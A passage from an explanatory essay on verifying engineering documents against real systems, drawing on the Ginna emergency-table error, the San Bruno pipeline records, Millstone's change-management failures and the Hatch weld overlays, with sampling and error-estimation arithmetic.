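US nuclear plants classify emergencies in four rising levels, from unusual event through alert and site area emergency to general emergency. Operators choose the level partly by judging the state of three barriers that keep radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system and the containment building. A table lists the conditions that count as the loss or potential loss of each barrier, so staff can classify an event quickly without working out its cause.

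Exelon, which ran Ginna, inadvertently introduced an incorrect threshold for a potential loss of containment when it revised this table. According to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, the error could have led Exelon to declare a general emergency late or miss a site area emergency. The NRC issued a notice of violation on 20 September 2016.

Under the rules generally used at US plants, staff declare a site area emergency when any two barriers are lost or potentially lost. They declare a general emergency when two are lost and the third is lost or potentially lost. The example below assumes that staff rely on the barrier table alone and that its error hides the threat to containment.

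| Fuel cladding | Coolant system | Containment | Correct level | Level from the faulty table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Lost | Potentially lost | General emergency | Site area emergency |
| Intact | Lost | Potentially lost | Site area emergency | Alert |

In the first row, a later reading might still reveal the threat to containment, and the plant would then declare a general emergency late. The delay would matter because a general emergency is the level at which a plant recommends that the public shelter or evacuate. In the second row, the plant might recover before anyone noticed, and the site area emergency would never be declared.

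The NRC classed the finding as white, meaning low to moderate safety significance. It inspected the plant again in October and closed the finding after concluding that Exelon had dealt with the problem (NRC, 2017). No wrong declaration appears in either account, and the NRC considered that Ginna had operated safely during 2016. That record gives little reassurance about the table, because staff need its thresholds only in a serious accident.

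The NRC had already cited Ginna over the same kind of document in 2008, because the plant had changed its emergency action levels between 1996 and 2001 without the agency's approval. Those changes made the emergency plan less effective. The 2016 error, by contrast, was unintentional.

A shift manager has about 15 minutes to classify a real accident, which is too little time to audit the classification table. She can still check whether the result fits what she sees. If the fuel cladding and the coolant system have failed and the pressure in containment is climbing, she has reason to doubt a table that does not lead to a general emergency. US emergency plans generally also let the person in charge declare an emergency level on her own judgement, so she does not have to follow a wrong threshold.

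### Say what should happen before acting

Before operating a control, an overseer should say what she expects to happen, how soon, and what she would see instead if the document were wrong, as she would in planned work. At Macondo, hydraulic pressure in the socket would have been a poor sign to watch, because the same pressure would close either a test ram or a variable bore ram. A camera that could follow the hose from the socket to its ram would have given better evidence of which ram was connected.

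An operator who has a choice should start with an action she can undo. A drilling crew can reopen a variable bore ram but cannot rejoin a pipe that a shear ram has cut. Pilots can return the cutout switches to their original position. A shift manager can lower an emergency level that turns out to be too high, but cannot recover the hours lost by delaying an evacuation.

But reversibility is only one consideration. A shear ram destroys the pipe, but a crew that delays using it may lose control of the well. Raising an emergency level can also do harm, since an evacuation can kill frail people. Suppose failing to declare a real general emergency would do 20 times as much harm as declaring one needlessly. The shift manager should then declare one once the probability that it is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the ratio were four to one, she should wait until the probability exceeded 20%.

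Once she has acted, she should watch for the result she named and set a time to stop and reconsider. Without a time limit, people tend to repeat an action the document describes as correct. The Lion Air captain kept trimming against MCAS for several minutes, and each correction worked just long enough to look like the right response.

### When checking first saves time

Suppose the chance that a drawing is wrong is *p*, and acting on a wrong drawing wastes *L* hours. Acting without a check then wastes *p* × *L* hours on average, while checking first always takes *t* hours. The check saves time when

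*t* < *p* × *L*.

If there is a 5% chance that the documents are wrong and a misdirected attempt wastes 24 hours, about as long as at Macondo, any check that takes less than 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 hours saves time on average. With a 1% chance of error the limit falls to about 14 minutes, and with a 20% chance it rises to 4.8 hours.

The calculation assumes that the check always finds any error that exists and never raises a false alarm, and that the responder then knows the right action at once. It also assumes that every hour of delay does the same harm, that a wrong attempt wastes time but damages nothing, and that nobody can check while others act.

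A less reliable check is worth less time. If it catches only 80% of wrong drawings, the limit drops from 72 minutes to 58. If it also wrongly flags 5% of correct drawings, and each false alarm wastes six hours, the limit is about 40 minutes.

People can often check and act at the same time. One team can try the control while someone else traces the hose or telephones the owner for drawings. If the drawing is wrong, the first team loses only the time until the person checking reports back. The table shows the average delay when 5% of drawings are wrong.

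| Approach | Check takes 1 hour | Check takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Act without checking | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Check, then act | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Act while someone else checks | 3 minutes | 36 minutes |

Thierens needed at least 12 hours to get the right drawings. At a 5% error rate, a good policy would have been to request them at the start and work on the panel in the meantime, rather than wait for them. Working before the drawings arrive makes sense only if the action is safe to try. If a mistake could mean cutting the wrong pipe or starting a fire, the check has to come first, and the 1.2-hour limit no longer applies because more than time could be lost.

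### When the response is wrong

A failed attempt is evidence about the drawing as well as the equipment. Suppose the drawing has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case the attempt is certain to fail. If the drawing is right, the attempt still fails 10% of the time because the equipment is faulty. After a failure, the chance that the drawing is wrong is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34.

One failed attempt has raised the probability that the documentation is wrong from 5% to 34%. If another misdirected attempt would also waste 24 hours, it is now worth spending up to 8.3 hours on a reliable check. A responder who reasonably skipped a two-hour check before the first attempt should do it before the second.

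A wrong drawing is harder to suspect when the equipment is unreliable. If the equipment fails half the time even when the drawing is right, one failure raises the chance of a wrong drawing only to about 10%, and checking the drawing is worth at most 2.3 hours. The Macondo responders faced a similar problem. Their blowout preventer had a leaking fitting, and one of its control pods had a dead battery, so they had mechanical explanations for a ram that didn't work. The leak was real, but finding it did not rule out the misconnected socket, which was also present.

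With 95% of drawings correct, an operator should normally follow the document on the first attempt, and the calculation supports only a short check before she does. A control-room manager might add that operators who doubt their documents will hesitate or improvise, and that written procedures exist to stop people from improvising under stress. The operator has good reason to doubt the document once the system has failed to respond as the document led her to expect. Even then, she can often turn to another approved procedure, as the crew on the day before the Lion Air crash did with the cutout switches.

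Some emergencies leave no time to check whether the documents are right. Boeing's own analysis, which a congressional committee published in 2020, indicated that an unwanted MCAS movement could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. A pilot cannot usefully check a manual in that time, so someone has to compare the manual with the aircraft before it flies.

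## Checking documents against the system

Few organisations can compare every statement in their documents with the system, so whoever plans the work has to choose which documents to check, how to check them and how many items to include. They must then record the discrepancies, judge how much each one matters and decide whether to check more.

### Choose which documents to check

CPCCo's *As-Built Verification Process* (2024) is a working procedure from Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State that the company is helping to clean up. An engineer called the design authority identifies "essential" and "support" drawings. A team must compare each one with the equipment when the drawing is new or when a change affects what it shows.

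Older drawings in the two classes are exempt until someone changes the equipment or moves the drawing up a class. The exemption saves a great deal of work, but it also lets old errors survive until then. An overseer who relies on such a drawing should ask when someone last compared it with the plant.

When NRC inspectors compare a plant with its safety report, their sampling base is half of the systems that the plant's technical specifications cover. They can use a risk analysis to judge which systems matter most, including features outside those specifications.

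A document deserves an early check if an error in it could hurt someone before anything else revealed the mistake. Isolation drawings and emergency tables therefore come before the drawing of a pump that operators start every day, because an error in that drawing would probably have caused trouble already.

Inspectors can also choose depth over breadth by following one item, such as a run of safety-related pipe, through purchasing, design checks, welding and testing. The NRC calls this a vertical-slice inspection. Good results give inspectors confidence in similar items covered by the same quality programme, but not in a part that bypassed the programme.

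### Choose a method

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Desk comparison | Conflicts between documents, and changes that nobody entered | An error that every document repeats |
| Walkdown | Missing, extra or mislabelled parts | Anything buried or enclosed, and faults that appear only in operation |
| Functional check | What a control or connection actually does | Functions that nobody operates during the check |
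| Network discovery | Devices that answer or transmit, whether or not anyone listed them | Devices that are off, silent or behind a firewall |
| Independent repetition | Errors that the first checker overlooked | Errors that neither checker could see |

Desk comparison takes little effort and should usually come first. At Hanford, a designer adds all completed changes to a draft drawing before the team takes it into the plant, so that the team doesn't spend its time rediscovering changes already recorded elsewhere.

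The team then walks down the system and checks whether the drawing matches it, whether workers carried out the recorded changes correctly, and whether anyone made changes without recording them. To find unrecorded changes, an inspector has to start from the pipe and check that each thing she sees there is on the drawing.

CPCCo also uses four "confidence levels" to set how closely the team must look. At level A, inspectors confirm concealed pipes and wires with a flow or continuity test, but they need not trace the exact route. At level B, they may skip that test if they have good reason to believe the drawing, for instance because a blue wire of the same gauge enters and leaves a conduit and ends at the right terminal. Level C requires only that they see the items in their relative positions. At levels A, B and C, they also check the labels.

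Level B can fail when several similar wires share a conduit, because two of them could be crossed inside it. At level D, which CPCCo allows only for rechecking, an engineer accepts a drawing because the system performs well. CPCCo rightly forbids level D for safety equipment, because reliable equipment can have wrong drawings, as the NRC's diesel generators showed.

A functional check can find some errors that a walkdown cannot, but only if it is done in a way that would expose them. The trim check that Colgan Air's technicians reported doing did not expose the error.

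A discovery program can scan a computer network by sending messages to every address in a range and listing what replies, or it can listen to passing traffic. Both methods examine the network itself, so they can find devices missing from the inventory. They will not find a modem that is switched off, and the resulting list doesn't show what each device controls. Scanning can also disturb old industrial controllers, so engineers may prefer to listen to traffic while a plant is running and scan during a shutdown.

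### Decide how many items to check

Suppose an inspector checks *n* items at random and each has a probability *p* of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that she finds at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of items that are wrong | 30 items checked | 150 items checked | 600 items checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
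| 2% | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 53% | 95% |

A sample of 30 is therefore enough to expose very bad documents, but it will usually miss an error rate of 0.5%.

If she finds no errors, she can calculate how high the error rate might still be. She looks for the rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

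*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a reviewer checks 150 items and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 2%. After 300 correct items, it is 1%. The 2% bound means that if more than 2% of the items were wrong, she would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no errors in 150, so the actual error rate may be lower than 2%.

Inspectors would have to check about 1,755 random facts without finding an error to support the error rate of one in 585 that the 30-fact isolation plan needed. The engineer would do much better to check the 30 facts in her own plan. Sampling is an inefficient way to make one job safe, but it is useful for judging a large body of documents or an AI developer's training data.

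Both formulas assume that the checker never misses an error. If she catches only 70% of them, a clean sample of 150 gives a bound of about 2.9% instead of 2%.

They also assume that errors are independent. Suppose again that one drawing in ten has 20% of its items wrong and the other drawings have no errors. An inspector who checks one item from each of 150 drawings has a 95% chance of finding an error. If she checks 50 items from each of three drawings, her chance drops to 27%, because all three drawings will probably be free of errors. People presumably choose the second method because it involves far less walking.

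A sample taken from a drawing's list of parts cannot include parts that the drawing omits. To find omissions, an inspector can pick random rooms or lengths of pipe and check that the drawing shows everything in them.

### Record the results and decide whether to continue

CPCCo recommends that inspectors highlight whatever matches the drawing and mark differences in red. The highlighting also records how many statements were right, a figure missing from the nuclear counts.

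For each red mark, the design authority decides whether the drawing or the equipment is wrong. An inspector should not simply change the drawing to match what she sees, because she may make an installation fault part of the approved design. If the equipment is wrong, workers correct it and the team checks it again.

How much a discrepancy matters depends on what a competent reader would do if she believed the document. Even a trivial discrepancy can be the visible part of an unrecorded modification, so the inspector should find out how it arose before dismissing it.

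Finding errors raises the upper bound, to about 3.2% with one error in 150 items and about 4.2% with two. To bring it back to 2% after one error, the inspector would need to check about 237 items in total and find no more errors. These figures are approximate, especially if she extends the sample after seeing the first result. She should write down her stopping rule before she starts, or she may keep adding items until she gets an answer she likes.

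Since errors cluster, she should first check the rest of the same drawing and other work by the same contractor or from the same modification, rather than take all the extra items from a fresh random sample. If she has found an error that could kill someone, she should stop people using the affected drawings during these checks, whatever the calculated error rate.

### Estimate what two checkers missed

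A second checker can help estimate how many errors remain. Suppose two people check the same drawings without seeing each other's marks. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists. Together they found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different errors.

The second checker found 28 of the first checker's 40 errors, or 70%. If she found 70% of all errors, her 35 represent 70% of the total, so the estimated total is

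40 × 35 / 28 = 50.

About three errors therefore remain to be found. The estimate is sensitive to how many errors the two lists share. If they had shared 25 instead of 28, the estimated total would be 56, with six still to find.

The method assumes that a checker is no more or less likely to find an error if the other checker has found it. This assumption fails when both checkers miss errors for the same reason. If the drawings also showed the wiring in a locked cabinet wrongly in 20 places, and neither checker opened it, their lists and their estimate would be the same. But the real total would be 70, and 23 errors would remain instead of three.

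The estimate can also be far too low without a locked cabinet, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 easy errors, each of which either checker finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each checker finds 10% of the time. Each checker then finds about 40 errors, with about 33 in common. Together they have found about 47 and estimate a total of 49, so they think only about two are left. But 33 remain, nearly all of them hard.

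People who trained together, carry the same checklist and work in the same poor light tend to miss the same things. A second person should therefore start with a clean copy and, where possible, use a different method, such as a continuity test instead of a visual inspection. But if the two people look for different sorts of error, their lists will overlap less and the estimate of remaining errors may be too high. Checkers should treat "about three remain" as a minimum, and a large estimate as a reason to keep looking.

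### San Bruno

Two careful checkers who both relied on the records for the gas pipeline under San Bruno, California, would have missed the same problem. On 9 September 2010, poorly planned electrical work at a terminal let the pressure rise in Line 132, a 30-inch Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pipeline. The pipe burst under a residential area and the gas caught fire. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) reports that eight people died and the fire destroyed 38 homes.

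PG&E's as-built drawings described the pipe as seamless, meaning it had no lengthwise weld that could split. In the wreckage, the NTSB found lengthwise welds of several types, some in pieces only about four feet long. The fracture had started in a partly welded seam. The NTSB concluded that this defect would have been visible when workers installed the pipe in 1956, but after the pipe was buried, nobody could correct the record by looking at it.

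PG&E later managed the safety of its pipelines with a computerised map and database. The NTSB found that this system did not contain complete and accurate information about the pipes, and that PG&E did not require it to. The company underestimated the danger from manufacturing faults and chose an inspection method for Line 132 that could not detect defects in a seam, so the inspection could not have shown that the description "seamless" was wrong.

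State and federal regulators had exempted existing pipelines from mandatory pressure tests, which the NTSB said would probably have revealed the defects. California's regulator also failed to notice the weaknesses in PG&E's safety programme. Every later decision about the buried pipe could therefore be based on the 1956 records without anyone checking that they were accurate.

The Los Angeles Times' *Error in Pacific Gas & Electric records didn’t affect inspection* (2011) reports that PG&E's lawyers told state regulators the company would not have inspected the line differently if its records had given the right type of seam. This claim has some support. The NTSB found that PG&E had disregarded known seam cracks elsewhere in Line 132, dating from its construction in 1948, and at least one seam leak, so the company might not have acted on a record that correctly described the seam as welded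 either.

That is a poor defence of the inspection programme, but it limits what better records alone could have achieved. A record that gave the correct seam type would still not have revealed a half-finished weld. An accurate description of the short pieces would have been a much stronger reason to dig.

PG&E (2012) also argued that before the accident the gas industry had considered cyclic fatigue (the slow growth of cracks as pressure rises and falls) a negligible threat to gas pipelines. This may explain why engineers did not expect an old flaw to grow, but not why PG&E treated known manufacturing defects as stable when it had never tested the line to 1.25 times its maximum operating pressure.

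### Correct the record or test the pipe

PG&E had set the maximum pressure for its Line 132 pipeline at 400 psi. An engineer can calculate such a limit from records of the steel, wall thickness and welds. She can also establish it directly by filling the pipe with water and raising the pressure to 125% of the limit (500 psi for Line 132). The test can include a "spike", a short period at a higher pressure, usually 139% of the limit (556 psi). The spike is meant to break the pipe at flaws that might otherwise grow later.

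The test requires the operator to shut the line, and if the pipe fails, the line may stay shut for a long time. In January 2011, the NTSB therefore preferred calculating the limit from records. It told PG&E to search for "traceable, verifiable, and complete" records, including any held by contractors or former employees, and to base the limit on the weakest section. If PG&E could not find such records, it would have to run the test.

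The request to search beyond the company's own files was sensible. After a bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, investigators obtained critical design records that a retired engineer had kept personally for decades.

By August, the NTSB had gone further and recommended a pressure test, including a spike, for every gas transmission pipeline built before 1970. This is the better policy for old buried pipes because complete records can still be wrong, as San Bruno's were about the steel, wall and seam. A pressure test loads the weak pieces even if no drawing shows them.

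A passed test shows that the pipe held that day, but not what the pipe is made of or whether a crack will grow over the next 20 years. Engineers still need records to plan repairs and decide when to test again.

The choice depends partly on how quickly the fact can change. Nobody should rely on a drawing to learn whether a valve is open or a circuit is live, because someone may have switched either one a minute ago. A worker can test the circuit before touching it, as IMCA's foreman did. A pipe's material or a cable's route rarely changes, so it makes sense to establish it once and correct the record for later users.

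The choice between taking direct readings and correcting the document also depends on how long each takes. In a hypothetical case, a direct reading takes half an hour and 40 jobs a year need it, for a total of 20 hours a year. If correcting the document takes 30 hours and keeping it correct takes five hours a year, after two years the correction will have saved as much time as it took. Even with a corrected document, people should keep taking the reading wherever a mistake could kill them. They also need the document to interpret the reading, because a gauge is little help if they don't know which pipe it is on.

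### Sample what nobody can see

The US pipeline regulator PHMSA (2019) issued a rule for steel gas transmission pipelines without reliable records. Under eCFR's *Verification of Pipeline Material Properties and Attributes*, an operator may group similar pipes by wall thickness, steel grade, manufacturing process and dates, then test the pipe when repairs or other work expose it. The operator continues until it has tested pipe at one excavation per mile, or at 150 excavations if the group is longer than 150 miles.

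An operator using a non-destructive method must take at least ten strength readings at each place it tests. An expert must have validated the method against destructive tests on comparable pipe. If the results contradict what the operator believed, the operator must expand the sample enough to be at least 95% confident in the properties it uses. Operators generally cannot use good results to raise the steel's recorded grade, which is sensible because overestimating a pipe's strength does more harm than underestimating it.

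If the excavations were random, 150 that found nothing unexpected would give an upper bound of 2% on the share of places with unexpected properties. But operators dig to make repairs or examine suspected faults, so the sample may not represent the rest of the group. The grouping can also depend on the doubtful records, because an engineer needs some idea of a pipe's grade and age to assign it to a group.

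Sampling is especially likely to miss a short section of pipe that differs from the rest. The section that burst at San Bruno was about 28 feet long. If it were the only bad section in a mile of pipe, a hole dug at one random point would have about one chance in 190 of exposing it. A pressure test is better for finding those few feet because it loads the whole mile, though excavations are better for learning what most of a pipeline is made of.

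### Grade each record by how someone verified it

Most buried pipes and cables will never be pressure-tested or dug up for inspection, so some entries on a map will always be more reliable than others. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) publishes a standard, ASCE 38, that grades the reliability of each entry from D (lowest) to A (highest). ASCE explains that people had often found existing utility records to be inconsistent, inaccurate or unreliable.

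| Quality level | What someone has done | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D | Compiled records, people's recollections and visible clues such as pavement cuts | The route, or whether the utility is there at all |
| C | Surveyed visible features such as manholes and matched them to the records | The route between those features |
| B | Traced the utility from the surface with instruments such as ground-penetrating radar | The depth, and anything the instruments could not detect |
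| A | Exposed the utility and measured its position | The position anywhere else along the route |

ASCE's *Standard Guideline for Investigating and Documenting Existing Utilities* (2022), the current edition, is voluntary, but an engineer who claims a quality level must carry out the tasks specified for it. Some jurisdictions have made the standard compulsory, including Colorado, whose law took effect in January 2019. ASCE (2022) also published a companion standard for recording and exchanging utility data.

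The grades help a designer decide where to spend money on better information. She can leave a cable at level D if it runs under a field where nobody will dig, and pay for a test hole where a new drain has to pass just below a gas main. A competent investigation also makes the blank areas of a plan more informative, because it includes a search for utilities that nobody recorded.

The grade helps only if the reader sees it. MnDOT's *Updated ASCE 38-22 utility engineering standard* (2023), from Minnesota's transport department, requires plans and specifications to include a note stating the quality level of the underground information. The note has space for only one level, so on a plan with mixed levels the engineer would also need to label the individual lines. CPCCo keeps its confidence level off the drawing, so a maintainer at Hanford cannot tell from an as-built drawing whether an inspector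 ran a continuity test or just looked at both ends of a conduit.

A quality level should also have a date beside it. If an engineer measured a cable precisely in 1995 and another contractor moved it in 2010, the measurement no longer gives the cable's location.

ASCE 38 mainly grades how well people know where a utility is. A surveyor could have dug to Line 132, measured its position to level A and still learned nothing about a bad weld a few feet away. An overseer who applies this kind of grading to other documents should therefore grade each property separately. The record for Line 132 might then have read "position: measured; seam type: from 1956 drawing, not verified".

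## Keeping documents true as the system changes

A corrected drawing stays correct only until someone changes the equipment. Management of change should then update every document the modification affects. Failures of this process are documented in detail in the US nuclear industry. NRC inspectors examined the three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut in 1995 and 1996, and the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) lists dozens of failures there, at almost every step of a change.

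### Following one change

Suppose an engineer wants to replace a worn cooling pump with a newer model that draws more current and needs different lubrication. In her request, she states what she wants to change, why, and which requirements the pump has to meet. People may skip this step when a job looks too small to count as a modification. At Millstone, someone added a horizontal section to a pipe that carried water away from the cooling system's strainers, and the plant had no record of a formal engineering review. During a long freeze, water that had leaked into the new section turned to ice and blocked it. Operators could no longer flush the strainers, and both cooling loops depended on that one pipe. (The NRC's notice dates the blockage to 8 January 1995 in one entry and 8 January 1996 in another.)

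The engineer then lists the documents that the new pump affects. The piping drawing, electrical schematic and parts list are easy to think of, but she also needs to find the settings of the relay that protects the motor, the lubrication instructions, the test procedure and the safety report. Staff at Millstone's Unit 3 missed a connection between testing and lubrication. Some feedwater pumps needed lubricating every 40 days, and the instruction was in their test procedure. In January 1995, staff extended the interval between tests to 90 days but did not change the lubrication requirement or make sure it was met.

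Small changes can also add up. Ten motors that each draw a little more current could overload an emergency generator, even though one alone may be harmless. The NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996), a letter to plant operators, cites an earlier survey's advice to track minor changes so that engineers can tell whether the total still fits the original calculations.

Next, someone other than the engineer approves the change, after a written evaluation of its effect on safety. The evaluation may leave out part of the work. When Millstone fitted new fuel racks in Unit 1's spent fuel pool in 1988, it also removed the diffusers that spread the returning water, but the evaluation did not mention them. Nobody evaluated their removal adequately until November 1995. In another case, at Unit 2, staff signed that reviews were done before doing them.

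During the work, the crew follows an approved package and marks any departure from it on the drawings. These marked-up drawings are the best record of the new configuration until the drawing office issues a revision. Their accuracy depends on the instructions and on the crew's honesty about departing from them. At Unit 1, the pool's return pipes should have had half-inch holes to let in air and stop water siphoning out, but the work instructions left out the holes. At Unit 2, workers installed a temporary modification to a tank with ropes and hoists that the approved design did not include.

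A functional check should then show whether the new pump does its job, but only if someone compares the results with the requirement. Millstone replaced cooling coils at Unit 3 in May 1995 and tested them in December. By May 1996, nobody had evaluated the data, which turned out to differ significantly from the purchase specification.

The drawing office now incorporates the marks and releases revised documents. If a plant makes 400 changes a year and each takes three months to reach the drawings, about 100 finished changes will be missing from them at any time. This backlog is less dangerous if readers who open a drawing also see a list of pending changes. A newly released document can be wrong too. Millstone installed a backup power system with an 80 ampere-hour battery, but listed the battery as 125 ampere-hours when it added the system to the safety report.

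Finally, someone has to remove the old copies from control rooms, workshops and vehicles. That person should compare private notes with the official documents before throwing the notes away, because the notes may be right, as some of the old books kept by NiSource's technicians were. At Millstone, engineers set motor relays using criteria that were outside document control and conflicted with the safety report, so one relay on a safety pump had to be reset.

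An inspector can look for signs of trouble at each step.

| Step | What an inspector might see |
|---|---|
| Request | Parts in the plant that no change record mentions |
| Review of documents | Packages that list the same few drawings whatever the change |
| Approval | Signatures dated before the evaluation |
| Work | No marks on the drawings after a long and difficult job |
| Test | Equipment back in service before anyone has evaluated the results |
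| Release | A growing backlog of unincorporated changes, or some that are over a year old |
| Withdrawal | Superseded drawings and handwritten notes at work stations |

### Temporary changes that become permanent

People often skip some of these steps for a temporary modification because they expect to remove it soon. In May 1990, Millstone's staff added jumpers (wires that bypass part of a circuit) to the controls of the booster pumps that sent cooling water to part of Unit 3. The jumpers were meant to resolve a concern about fire protection, but they disabled part of the pumps' automatic start. To compensate, staff added steps to the alarm procedure telling operators to start the pumps by hand.

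A later revision of the procedure dropped those steps without a written safety evaluation. Operators then had neither the full automatic start nor the instruction that replaced it, but the safety report still described the automatic start. The jumpers remained until 1996. About 70 monthly audits of temporary modifications missed the problem, as did four reviews by a plant committee.

If each audit had independently had even a 5% chance of finding the problem, the chance that all 70 would miss it was 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%. The audits were therefore probably repeating the same uninformative check, such as confirming that the jumpers were still on the list. An expiry date would help more, because when it arrived, staff would have to either remove the modification or put it through the full procedure as a permanent change.

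### What US nuclear law requires

The rule reproduced in Chan Robles' *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* requires a nuclear plant's operator to turn safety requirements correctly into drawings, specifications, procedures and instructions, and to have someone check the design (design control). The operator must also control how it issues and changes those documents (document control), and people must follow them when doing work that affects quality. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*.

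An operator may make some changes without asking the NRC first. At the time of the Millstone inspections, it could do so if the change did not alter the plant's technical specifications or raise an "unreviewed safety question", a phrase the NRC later replaced with more specific criteria. The operator had to keep a written evaluation explaining why the change qualified, and then update the safety report to include the change's effects.

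Correcting the safety report is not enough if the plant itself may be wrong. Unit 3's report said that either a low-water signal or a loss-of-power signal would automatically start a feedwater pump, but only the low-water signal worked. In 1995, staff deleted the loss-of-power signal from the report without a written evaluation of whether the plant was safe without it.

Operators must also ensure that the information they give the NRC, and the records it requires them to keep, are complete and accurate "in all material respects". In a December 1995 letter about its deteriorating radioactive waste building, Millstone's operator described a formal problem report and the results of an investigation into the cause. But the only such report was dated January 1996, and the investigation did not finish until March.

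### From Millstone to the other plants

The NRC had known about weak design records since the 1980s, when its inspectors found operators modifying plants without understanding the basis of the plants' design. It relied largely on operators to improve the records voluntarily. In 1993, it drafted a letter asking operators to describe their programmes for design records, but dropped it after all but one commenter called it unnecessary. The agency had also cut back its most demanding design inspections after a survey of the burden they imposed.

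The discoveries at Millstone ended this approach. In April, the NRC (1996) announced that the operator would have to supply information under oath before restarting Unit 3. The other two units were already shut down. In August, the agency ordered the operator to pay for independent oversight of its corrections.

Other plants besides Millstone also had problems. In a survey that spring, the NRC found that 12 sites with 23 reactors needed better procedures to keep refuelling within design assumptions. Some sites had no procedure for controlling how long staff waited before moving fuel.

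On 9 October 1996, the NRC wrote to the country's other nuclear operators and gave them 120 days to reply under oath. Each had to describe how it controlled its design and configuration and how it found and corrected problems. It also had to explain why it believed that its procedures and equipment matched the design requirements and that its controls worked overall. An operator that had never reviewed its design records had to say why. The NRC (1996) explained in a press release that Millstone was exempt because the independent oversight covered essentially the same issues.

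The letters required operators to justify their confidence instead of waiting for inspectors to disprove it, and the NRC used the replies to plan inspections. For two years, operators could also avoid fines for errors they found by searching their own safety reports. After that, the NRC could increase fines for errors its inspectors discovered. Reported design-basis issues rose at that time, which suggests that operators looked harder.

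Outside auditors doubted that letters alone would be enough. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* reproduces a May 1997 report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress. The auditors wrote that the NRC was no longer confident that all plants were operating as designed. After examining Millstone and two other troubled plants, they concluded that the NRC had relied heavily on operators' promises and had not forced them to correct their problems until the operators had shut the plants down.

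An operator could also reply truthfully under oath and still miss an error, because the reply described its controls rather than the result of comparing every record with the plant. The NRC sent the same letter to Southern Nuclear, which ran the Hatch plant in Georgia. Southern Nuclear had misdescribed a weld to the regulator the year before, and did so again four years later.

### The weld at Hatch

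In 1988, an examination at Hatch found signs of a flaw in a weld that joined a pipe to the reactor vessel. Workers covered the weld with a layer of new weld metal, called an overlay. A full structural overlay can carry the load even if the weld beneath it fails. Hatch had a "design" overlay, which relies partly on the original weld. NRC guidance called for an examination every second refuelling stop.

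According to the operator's account in *Response to Apparent Violation in NRC Inspection Report No. 05000321/2016010* (Vineyard, 2016), Southern Nuclear incorrectly told the NRC in 1995 that all of Unit 1's overlays were full structural ones, and the NRC agreed to longer intervals between examinations. In 2000, the company repeated the error when answering a question from the NRC, and extended the interval again.

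The records of the 1988 work still existed, but Hatch's inspection programme tracked only each overlay's category, which did not show whether the overlay was full structural. To find out, someone had to search the old design change packages one by one. People had reviewed the submissions, but the plant had no formal procedure at the time for validating information before sending it to the regulator.

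The error may have had physical consequences. *Weld Overlay Issue* (Collins, 2016), a set of NRC slides, describes a possible first case of a crack growing into an overlay made of an alloy that experts considered resistant. The slides do not name the plant, but their dates match Hatch. They also show ultrasonic examinations between 1988 and 2016, so if this was the same weld, staff had examined it at times. More frequent examinations might have found a crack sooner.

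In 2016, workers upgraded the overlay to a full structural one. Staff also found and upgraded an inadequate overlay on a second weld. Southern Nuclear promised a table showing each overlay's type, material, date and examination schedule. The table corrects the original fault by showing staff the property that determines how often they must examine the weld.

The NRC treated the misstatements as unintentional. Its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2016 lists only one fine against an operating reactor, at another plant where contractors had deliberately skipped fire patrols. NRC policy allows the agency to waive a fine for an unintentional violation if the operator corrects it. This leniency is reasonable, since an engineer who expects a fine for every old mistake has less reason to search the files.

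### Chemical plants and aircraft manuals

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule requires US chemical plants that handle large quantities of dangerous substances to review and approve changes other than like-for-like replacements. They must also update the affected procedures and certify each year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. This prevents a procedure from going decades without attention, but a manager can sign the certificate without watching anyone use the procedure. The certification also does not cover the plant's drawings.

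An aircraft's manufacturer usually maintains a manual that many airlines use. One correction can therefore protect a whole fleet, but only after someone reports the error and the revision reaches every copy. Raytheon's manual, for example, showed the drum backwards until after the Colgan Air crash. A regulator can make an urgent correction compulsory.

### How errors build up

A simple model shows how even a fairly careful organisation accumulates errors. Suppose a plant makes 400 changes a year and fails to document 3% of them, adding 12 errors. Checks find and remove 20% of the standing errors each year. The number of errors stops growing when removals equal additions:

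0.20 × *S* = 12, so *S* = 60.

The number of errors in the documents settles at *N* × *u* / *r*, where *N* is the number of changes a year, *u* is the share that staff fail to document and *r* is the share of existing errors that checks remove each year. A plant that starts with perfect documents has about 40 errors after five years and 54 after ten. If it then stops checking, the total grows by 12 every year without limit.

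Managers can reduce the long-term stock of errors to 40 either by cutting undocumented changes from 3% to 2% or by raising the share of errors removed from 20% to 30%. The first is a change of one percentage point and the second a change of ten, but a point of one may take much more work than a point of the other.

The table compares an extra review of every change with extra checks of existing documents. It assumes that either method is enough to reach 40, and that checking 10% more of the documents removes 10% more of the errors.

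| Extra review per change | Time to check every document once | Yearly cost of extra reviews | Yearly cost of extra checks | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10,000 hours | 400 hours | 1,000 hours | Reviews |
| 5 hours | 10,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 1,000 hours | Checks |
| 5 hours | 40,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 4,000 hours | Reviews |

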